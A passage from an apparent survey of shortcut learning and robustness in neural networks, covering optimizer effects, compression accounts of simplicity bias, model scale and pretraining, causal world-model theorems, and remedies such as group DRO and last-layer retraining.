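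*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the Muon optimizer with SGD. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at once, at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weakest first.

One test of how this affects shortcuts used images of handwritten digits with one added pixel, in a different place for each of the ten digits. Either the digit or the pixel was enough to determine the label. The trained networks were then tested on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was very bright, the pixel was the stronger feature, and Muon did better because it learned the digit at the same time.

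The pixel is presumably the simpler feature by Shah and colleagues' definition, since a classifier needs only to check whether it is lit. But SGD learned the digit first when the pixel was faint. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on its size, the optimizer, and the shape of the boundary it requires.

Learning one pattern at a time can also help a network find what different tasks have in common. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all related by the same simple rule, but trained on only two outputs for each input. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and applied it correctly to unseen combinations, whereas with the simplified Muon it learned the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the others.

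The pixel experiment compared the highest accuracy each optimizer reached during training, measured on digits without the pixel. Developers can choose to stop at that point only if they have similar data without the shortcut. At the end of a longer run, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD still relied more on the digit, while Muon relied more on the pixel.

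## Do more data, larger models and pretraining help?

A larger dataset usually contains more exceptions to a shortcut, which can lead a network to learn a better feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how much data a network needs before it switches from an easy feature to a harder one. The theory also predicts that still more data can make a network less robust.

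### When a longer rule is worth its cost

The theory treats learning as compression. Suppose that two people have the same pictures, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule for predicting labels from pictures, followed by the corrections the rule needs. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections, while an accurate one may be long but needs few. The expected total is

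total bits = L + N × (h + w)

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, h is the number of bits per label that even the best predictor would need, and w is the extra number that this rule wastes. Since h is the same for every rule, the best rule is the one with the smallest L + N × w. The first part is fixed, and the second grows with the amount of data.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.20 bits per example, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.01 bits per example.

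| Examples | Shortcut | Core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 2,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,100 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 100,000 | 20,100 bits | 3,000 bits |

The learner switches to the core rule at

N = (2,000 − 100) / (0.20 − 0.01) = 1,900 / 0.19 = 10,000

If the shortcut were right in every training example, the longer rule would have no errors to correct, and no amount of similar data would make it worthwhile. The same is true of Colored MNIST as first designed, where color was simpler than digit shape and predicted the training labels more accurately.

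The core rule can also lose its advantage as the data grow. A third rule might use a complicated set of clues to identify which data environment an example came from, then apply whatever correlation holds there. If this rule takes 50,000 bits to describe and wastes none on the examples, it beats the core rule above 48,000 / 0.01 = 4.8 million examples. But it would fail in an environment with different correlations. In this example, the core rule is best only between 10,000 and 4.8 million examples.

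### A test with colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on a variant of Colored MNIST, in which a network again had to tell low digits from high ones. The images came from two environments. In one, images labeled low were green and those labeled high were red, and in the other the colors were reversed. Some images also had a strip of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge, and each environment had its own list of strip patterns. A network that memorized the lists could identify the environment from the strip and then infer the label from the color.

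In the first scenario, there were no strips and the digit always matched the label. Three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so color alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. In the second, the environments were equally common, which made color useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit matched the label only 85% of the time. The strip and color together always predicted the label correctly, but a model had to memorize 100 patterns to use them.

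As predicted, the networks in the first scenario relied on color when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. In the second scenario, the networks relied most on the digit with a moderate amount of data, and less with more data as they learned the strips.

To predict where each switch would happen, the researchers needed the length of each rule. They estimated it by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label, and adding up how much worse the predictions were along the way than at the end:

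L ≈ Σᵢ (loss after i examples − final loss)

By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of strip patterns. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making color less reliable led to an earlier switch to the digit, and adding strip patterns led to a later switch away from the digit.

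These results strongly support the theory's account of how features compete, taking as given how quickly a network learns each one alone. The theory doesn't explain why networks learn some features faster. It also compares rules that use entirely separate features, so it predicts abrupt switches, but the networks changed gradually and seemed to mix features along the way. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were simple, whereas ordinary photographs contain many partly reliable features. The experiment doesn't estimate how much data a large model would need to reach either switching point.

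### Variety and quantity

More data of the same kind changes only N. More varied data can make the shortcut fail more often, which increases its waste and makes the switch happen earlier. Variety can also help when the shortcut never fails in training. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

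In their task, a trigger word appears twice in a sequence of random tokens, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is the same as the one after the first. Every training sequence has ℓ random tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ before the second, so the answer is always the token in the middle. The network can learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, a mechanism called an induction head, or it can learn to copy the middle token. Both rules give the right answer on every training sequence, but only the first works when the two runs of random tokens differ in length.

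Which one the network learns depends on the variety of gap lengths, measured by

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. If every sequence has the same gap, R is 1. If gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, it is about 0.14, and for gaps from 10 to 109 it is about 0.04. Kawata and colleagues prove that the network learns the general rule if R is below a certain threshold and fails on some new sequences if R is above another. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger words. The result holds even with unlimited data, so in this task quantity cannot make up for a lack of variety.

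The network has to learn the positional rule separately for each gap length, while what it learns about the trigger applies to all of them. In terms of the compression theory, variety seems to make the shortcut longer to describe without making it less accurate. The proof covers a one-layer network trained with a single large step for each of its two weight matrices, although ordinary training produced a similar transition.

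In *DIVE* (2026), language models trained on 12,000 tasks with a wide range of tools did better on unfamiliar tools than models trained on 48,000 tasks that all used the same search and browsing tools. Adding more of the uniform tasks sometimes widened the gap. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, since the models may simply have learned more skills from the varied tasks. Variety can also be harmful if it is tied to the task, as when Xing and colleagues gave each robot task its own camera viewpoint.

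### Larger models

Early evidence suggested that larger networks could be worse for minority groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA, giving each of the four combinations of hair color and gender equal total weight. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower. Waterbirds showed the same pattern, with worst-group error rates of 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for the large ones.

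A large network can follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. When the exceptions carry extra weight, a small network has to find a rule that covers them because it can't memorize them. In one simulation, 300 of 3,000 examples were exceptions, so a model that followed the spurious feature had to memorize about 300 examples. The core feature was very noisy, and a model that followed it had to memorize every example that the noise made misleading. The researchers proved for a linear model that training favors whichever option requires less memorization.

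Less data therefore worked better in some cases. Discarding CelebA images until all four groups were the same size left only 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full set, and their average errors were almost equal. When the groups were balanced, larger networks also had lower worst-group error.

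Later studies found that the effect of size depends on how the network is trained. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training, without extra weight for small groups. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any of their main comparisons. On Waterbirds and MNLI, larger networks did better if they were pretrained, but not if they were trained from scratch. The two studies are compatible, because the 2020 study also found that networks of every size did badly on the worst group without the extra weight.

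LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced, for example by making blond and non-blond images equally common. The gains reached 12 percentage points for networks that fitted the training data perfectly and 40 for those that did not. When the classes were unbalanced or balanced in an unsuitable way, larger networks did no better or did worse. For instance, repeating images from the smaller class could lead a network to memorize the few exceptions in that class.

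*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is a much larger comparison, of 194 models trained on images and captions from the web. These models classify an image by finding the description that fits it best, without further training for the task. The paper tests them on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can mislead, as when a country car appears on a city street beside a traffic light. The table shows the rank correlation between each model property and accuracy.

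| Property | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons where only the size of the model's image network changed, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The drop was not consistent, since the larger model did better on the worst group in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one series of four increasingly large models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. These results suggest that size had no dependable effect on worst-group accuracy when there were two misleading cues.

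The evidence on data quality is also mixed. Sarridis and colleagues compare models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion image-caption pairs with models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. On the worst UrbanCars group, the first set averaged 78.7% and the second 54.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the models may also differ in other ways. In another pair of collections, with about a billion examples each, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered version scored much higher on ImageNet and CelebA.

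Larger models can also do worse on particular kinds of questions while improving overall. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 models from four families. In categories where a larger model scored lower than a smaller one from the same family, they found 4,342 questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong. Some reversals would occur by chance with so many comparisons, but 13 types of question showed the pattern in more than one family. This suggests that something about those questions causes the reversals, though not necessarily a shortcut.

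These results don't settle what happens in the largest current models, because the 194 models had at most 3.6 billion parameters. Newer language models accepted fewer false causal claims in CausalT5k, but successive models differ in size, data and training method at once.

### What pretraining can supply

Pretraining gives a network useful features before it sees the task. In the compression theory, this shortens the core rule. If pretraining cut the invented rule from 2,000 bits to 290, the network would switch to it after 190 / 0.19 = 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. By the same reasoning, pretraining could also shorten a complicated rule for identifying the environment, so that the network abandons the core rule after fewer examples.

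In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found that pretraining helps much more when a network meets conditions its training data did not cover than when a correlation in that data stops holding. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using daytime photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Pretraining may help it classify photographs taken at night. It would probably help less if outdoor cats became common, since the training data already includes some outdoor cats but the network has learned to associate cats with being indoors.

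For a simple linear classifier, the researchers proved that training ends at

final weights = w_data + w_start

The training data alone determine w_data. The other term, w_start, is the part of the initial weights that lies along directions in which the training data do not vary. Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it can affect how the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs but not how it treats inputs within the range of the training data.

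Experiments with ImageNet gave a similar result. In one, a color tint matched the label in training but not in the test. In others, the test images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down. The researchers compared each pretrained network's test accuracy with the accuracy expected of a network trained from scratch that did equally well on ordinary images. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when the tint was misleading, but a substantial one when the images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down.

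This seems to conflict with Pham and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds. The results differ partly because the measures differ. A network that improves equally on ordinary and mismatched images can have higher worst-group accuracy without any advantage on the ImageNet measure. Waterbirds also contains 240 exceptions to the background rule, and good initial features may help a network generalize from them instead of memorizing them. The proof for linear classifiers describes the end of training when there is a unique best solution on the data, so it does not cover a large network that can fit its training set in many ways.

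Pretraining can still make a small, carefully chosen dataset more useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 CelebA photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair from blond to another color or the reverse. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on these 64 images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the whole CelebA training set, while keeping its accuracy high. Every picture showed a woman, so gender could not predict hair color, and pairing each photograph with its edited copy removed most other cues. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy.

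### Learning to avoid unfamiliar shortcuts

Removing one known correlation doesn't necessarily protect a model from others. Yang and colleagues tested whether training on examples of some shortcuts helps a model avoid new ones. They used SpuriVerse, their collection of 124 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly because of a misleading cue. Each question comes with ten synthetic images that contain the same cue.

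Neither extensive pretraining nor large size was enough to avoid these errors. The 15 models scored between 15% and 38% on the original questions. GPT-4o scored lowest, partly because the questions were drawn from its own errors. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 31% and the 11-billion version 38%, although the larger version did better on ordinary questions. The larger Qwen 2.5 model scored four points higher than the smaller one. Warning a model about misleading cues and asking it to describe them first helped more than asking it to reason step by step, but the best score was only 52%.

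In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained two models on about 70% of the patterns and tested them on a different 20%, using five different splits. The table gives accuracy on real images with unseen patterns, and then on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 11B: unseen patterns / ordinary | Qwen 2.5, 7B: unseen patterns / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 73.4% | 35.2% / 81.2% |
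| Ordinary questions | 48.8% / 71.2% | 34.4% / 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% / 66.5% | 45.6% / 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0% / 56.8% | 78.4% / 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary together | 71.2% / 64.7% | 64.8% / 74.5% |

The ordinary and synthetic sets were about the same size, so the difference between them comes from their content. The comparison between original and synthetic images is less clear, because there were ten times as many synthetic ones.

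Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues and looking at the whole scene. They interpret the drop in scores on ordinary questions as a sign that the models had been relying on shortcuts there too. But the most obvious answer was wrong in nearly every misleading example, so the models may instead have learned to reject obvious answers. That would raise scores on new misleading questions and lower them on ordinary ones, much as the results show. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could fine-tune models on a mixture in which the conspicuous cue is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then test both cases on unseen patterns.

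## Does robust behavior require a causal model?

One demanding kind of robustness requires causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A system with causal knowledge could work out which of its cues would remain reliable if the world changed. For other kinds of robustness, a system might manage without that knowledge, through good habits and varied training data.

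### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem makes a single decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The environment is a causal graph in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of the variables or none.

The result requires that the decision not affect the parts of the environment that influence the payoff. Classification meets this condition because labeling a scan doesn't change the patient's lungs. Most reinforcement learning tasks don't meet it, since the agent's actions change the environment, as moves do in a game. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but have not proved that it does. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because if one option were always best, the agent would have nothing to learn.

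The strongest assumption concerns the interventions the agent must handle. An intervention may fix any variable at a value, including variables the agent can't see, or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding a constant. A lottery may also choose between several interventions. The agent knows which intervention or lottery is in force but gets no chance to practice. (Telling the agent makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge.) In every case, the agent's regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected payoff, must be at most some limit δ.

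If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph over the variables that influence the payoff, along with all its probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximation that may leave out weak effects and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The theorem holds for almost all environments. An exception is an environment where some variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, because the best decision never depends on that variable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose low-regret decisions under interventions.

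### Recovering the model from a choice between two options

The proof shows how to work out the model from the agent's choices. In an invented example, an agent chooses between boots and shoes without seeing the grass. Boots on wet grass or shoes on dry grass earn 1, and the wrong choice earns 0. A sprinkler affects the grass. An observer knows the payoffs and wants to find p, the probability that the grass is wet when somebody turns the sprinkler on.

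Told that the sprinkler is on, the agent chooses boots, which shows only that p is above 0.5. The observer then sets up a lottery. With probability q, somebody turns the sprinkler on, and otherwise somebody dries the grass, in which case shoes are better. The expected advantage of boots is

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

so an optimal agent switches from shoes to boots at q = 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8.

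With the sprinkler off, the agent chooses shoes, so the observer uses a lottery in which somebody might wet the grass instead. If this gives a 0.1 probability of wet grass, the graph needs an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass, because the probability was 0.8 with the sprinkler on. The observer then leaves the sprinkler alone and repeats the procedure to get the overall probability of wet grass. If that is 0.31, the sprinkler must be on 30% of the time. This last step works only if the graph includes every common cause, which the theorem assumes.

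The estimate is less precise if the agent has some regret. If δ is 0.05, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, and the observer's estimate of p could range from 0.76 to 0.84.

The observer sees only the agent's choices, so "learned a causal model" means that those choices contain the information in one. The theorem doesn't show that the agent reasons about causes, since a table of the best choice for every lottery would contain the same information, although it would have to cover infinitely many lotteries.

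Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from a shadow on the lung. The shadow is still informative if pneumonia becomes more common, but not if somebody paints shadows onto all the scans. A classifier can respond correctly to both changes only if it represents pneumonia as the cause of the shadow. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data alone usually can't settle which way causation runs, so no training method can guarantee this kind of robustness without further data or assumptions.

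### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Here the environment's rules stay fixed and the goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

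Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every goal. If n is greater than 1, its choices then determine an estimate of each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on 101-step goals must have a model that estimates a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10% of that rate must still have a model accurate to within 0.22. The maximum error shrinks as goals get longer.

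The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. A robot can aim for the door to open more than 60 times in 100 presses or at most 60 times, and it has to commit to one aim with its first move. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. Varying the threshold until the robot's choice flips shows roughly how often the button works.

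Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered models was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem implies that agents that optimize only immediate outcomes need no world model. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal that it must reach with its first action, no procedure can derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. For example, if one button opens the door more often than another, it is the better choice whether it works 90% of the time or 20%.

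| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment, through interventions | The goal |
| The agent's task | One decision that leaves the environment unchanged | Many actions that change the environment |
| What its choices reveal | Causes and effects among the variables that influence the payoff | How likely each action is to lead from one state to another |

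Adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two dials always move at the same moment because the first drives the second. An agent can plan well if it knows how likely each pair of readings is after each action, even though those probabilities don't show which dial drives the other. But if somebody took hold of the second dial, the agent would need to know the direction of causation to predict what the first would do.

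### Success on familiar data

Neither theorem applies to a system that does well only on data like its training data. A cow classifier that relies on grass has low regret on pastures but high regret on other backgrounds, so it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. Its held-out accuracy is no evidence that it has a causal model. The theorems don't rule one out either, since a system can learn more than its behavior requires.

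Most real systems are robust to some changes and not to others. Richens and Everitt expect such systems to have learned some of the causal structure, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. The theorems also describe successful agents without showing how to produce them.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies how far accurate prediction can go without knowledge of the underlying laws. It gives the example of Kepler, who could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits, while Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems.

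The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet had not moved.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which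 doesn't involve distance. The search found Newton's formula in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple comparison program that was given the masses and positions directly.

That program had an important advantage over the transformer. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could not work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from the paths, and the search again found a wrong formula. The exact formulas probably mean little, because such a search can produce strange results when predictions are inaccurate. But the model clearly did not apply Newton's law, and Vafa and colleagues conclude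 that it behaved as if it had separate rules for particular cases.

These results don't conflict with the theorems. Predicting where an undisturbed planet will go next involves no interventions and no choice of goals, so a model can do it very well without representing forces.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe as a more general test for a world model. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some rules over others when a few examples fit many rules. The probe checks whether this tendency matches a proposed description of the world.

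In the board game Othello, for example, the state of the world is the position of the pieces, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labeled sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at the predictions for other sequences. A model that thinks in terms of boards should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The probe measures both:

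respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = P(different predictions | different boards)

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for respecting the board state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states, on a scale adjusted so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

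The trained model was better at distinguishing boards with different legal moves (0.63) than boards with the same ones (0.46). Similar models often put pieces in the wrong places when reconstructing the board but still got the set of legal moves right. They had apparently learned as much about the board as next-move prediction required.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, each of the 100 datasets used a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

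A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the world. In another test, the researchers trained models to predict which color had more pieces on the Othello board. A transformer pretrained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful about the board, even though it didn't generalize according to the board from 100 examples.

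Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The masses were constant within each system, so a model could have found the pattern by noticing that the number multiplied by the squared distance stayed the same. The test used only five solar systems and one form of prompt, so it is weak evidence about what the models knew of gravity, but it shows that they did not use the law of gravitation when the prompt did not mention it.

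### The argument from missing interventions

Some researchers argue that language models cannot learn causal reasoning from their usual training. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) argues that these models repeat causal facts from their training text instead of making causal inferences. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) presents a version of the argument that covers both main stages of training.

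The pretraining loss depends only on how often words occur together, so it is the same for two worlds with different causes but matching observations, like the two explanations of the X-ray tokens. When later training rewards correct final answers, a model that confuses correlation with causation gets the same reward as one that reasons properly, as long as both reach the same answer.

Both steps depend on what the data include. The two worlds produce the same text only if nobody runs an experiment and writes about it. Similarly, a reward for correct answers can separate good reasoning from bad if the two lead to different answers on some training questions. The scenarios in CausalT5k, for instance, penalize a model for treating a tempting association as a cause.

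Chang and Geng illustrate the hidden common cause with a robot that places items on shelves. Items fall off the red shelves more often because those shelves happen to stand near a conveyor belt that shakes the floor. A robot that learns only from its failures may conclude that it should avoid red shelves.

Their separation theorem concerns this structure, with a hidden C that causes both X and Y and no arrow between X and Y. It has two parts:

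- If a learner's reward depends only on observed pairs of X and Y, nothing in the reward rules out a direct effect of X on Y.
- If the learner can also set X and record what follows, it finds that P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y), so X has no effect. With enough trials, it can reject the false arrow.

The second part assumes that the learner's model class can represent hidden causes and that no effects cancel exactly. In a 500-episode simulation, a learner that used only outcomes became 99% confident in the false arrow. When a learner also used interventional evidence, its confidence in that arrow fell to 1% after about 50 episodes.

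Epistemic regret minimization, the method that gives the paper its name, adds a penalty for wrong predictions about interventions. The penalty is the gap between the distribution of outcomes the learner's causal model predicts after an intervention and the distribution the learner observes. It can be large even when every final answer is correct. In Chang and Geng's tests on language models, criticism of the causal reasoning in an answer came from a second model or a prepared text. They made no real interventions in these tests and did not train a language model with the penalty.

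Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make the stronger claim that neither fine-tuning nor examples in a prompt can let a model distinguish causal graphs whose observations look nearly alike. Their proof assumes that training barely changes the model's measure of similarity between inputs, which need not hold for real models. Their main example is also mistaken. They say that observations can distinguish the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ from the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, but these graphs imply the same independence relations, so no learner could tell them apart from those relations. They propose asking a language model what would happen under various interventions and combining its answers. If that works, the model must have learned something about interventions from its training, which is hard to reconcile with the broader argument that text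 carries no such information.

### When an agent's own actions count as interventions

Another theorem by Chang and Geng limits their argument. If an agent sets X by its own control signal, regardless of what usually causes X, then

P(Y | agent sets X = x) = P(Y | do(X = x))

This applies to a language model that runs code or changes a database, provided that its choice doesn't depend on hidden factors that also affect the result. For such an agent, even a reward based only on the outcome provides interventional information, because the outcome follows from the agent's own action. The first part of the separation theorem therefore applies to learners that only observe X or answer questions about it, but not to learners that set X themselves. The simulation likewise shows that interventional evidence is valuable, but it doesn't show that learning from outcomes must fail whenever an agent acts.

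But an agent has to intervene on the right variable. The robot chooses a shelf, and each shelf has both a color and a location. However many shelves it tries, it can't separate the effects of color and location unless somebody repaints or moves a shelf. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could not move the coin.

### Learning to experiment by watching

An agent can also learn how to intervene without intervening during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) compare this to learning to be a scientist by reading about past experiments. Their agents trained only by imitating recordings of an expert.

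In each episode, a new random causal graph linked five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D either was the best variable to set for raising E or lay on the causal path from that variable to E.

The trained agents ran their own experiments on the new graphs and then earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. They had therefore learned to use a causal link that never appeared in their training data. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the agents also learned to experiment on just the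 relevant ones, including in combinations they had never seen.

Further tests showed that the agents had to intervene in the new environment, not just observe it. They had learned a procedure for finding causes from passive training, but they learned the facts about each new graph from their own experiments. This is consistent with the limits on what observation can reveal. The recordings also contained the results of interventions that the agents had not made themselves. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental when somebody reads the paper, and the same is true of experimental data in a language model's training text.

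Explanations in the training data can provide information that the examples alone do not. In another task, the correct object always differed from the others in shape, color and texture, so the examples did not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when the features later pointed to different objects, and those that learned from explanations about color or texture chose by that feature.

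In a related task, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-token prediction, had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could apply this experimental strategy to the third only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce a useful causal strategy, but they depend on favorable data. The expert always experimented well, the graphs were small and had no loops, and the agents had exactly the right inputs and actions for the task. Most text on the internet is much less orderly. Lampinen and colleagues expect that training that includes active practice will generally produce more robust strategies.

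The experiments also suggest that an agent could be robust without starting with a model of the new environment, if it can safely experiment after the change and build one then. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that must respond well to a change without practice, so they need the causal model in advance. A medical classifier can't experiment first, because it has to label the next patient's scan.

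## Which remedies work, and what do they need?

Many training methods use extra information to make a network rely on the core feature instead of a shortcut. This may be a label for the spurious feature on every example, a small set of examples in which the shortcut fails, edited examples, or a record of each example's source. A few methods need only an assumption about which features a network learns first. These requirements limit where a method is useful, because people must suspect a shortcut before they can label it.

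### Group labels on every example

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a network to do well on the group where it currently does worst. Sagawa and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for it and tested it on Waterbirds, where the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The objective is

min_θ max_g (average loss on group g)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

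1. Take some training examples and measure the loss for their groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network, multiplying each example's influence by its group's weight.

Groups with high losses gain influence until the network improves on them. This requires a background label for each of the 4,795 training images.

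With standard settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the hair-color task, where it did no better than ordinary training. The networks had classified nearly every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters, which keeps a network from memorizing its training set. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Small groups still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

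After a wider search over settings, group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group, up from 63.7% with ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. A simpler method, sampling all groups equally often, scored 88.0% on the worst group. But on MNLI, the inference dataset, equal sampling scored only 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

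### Retraining the last layer

A much smaller set of labeled examples can be enough. The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers have calculated and decides how much each one counts toward each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only this layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
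2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant features.

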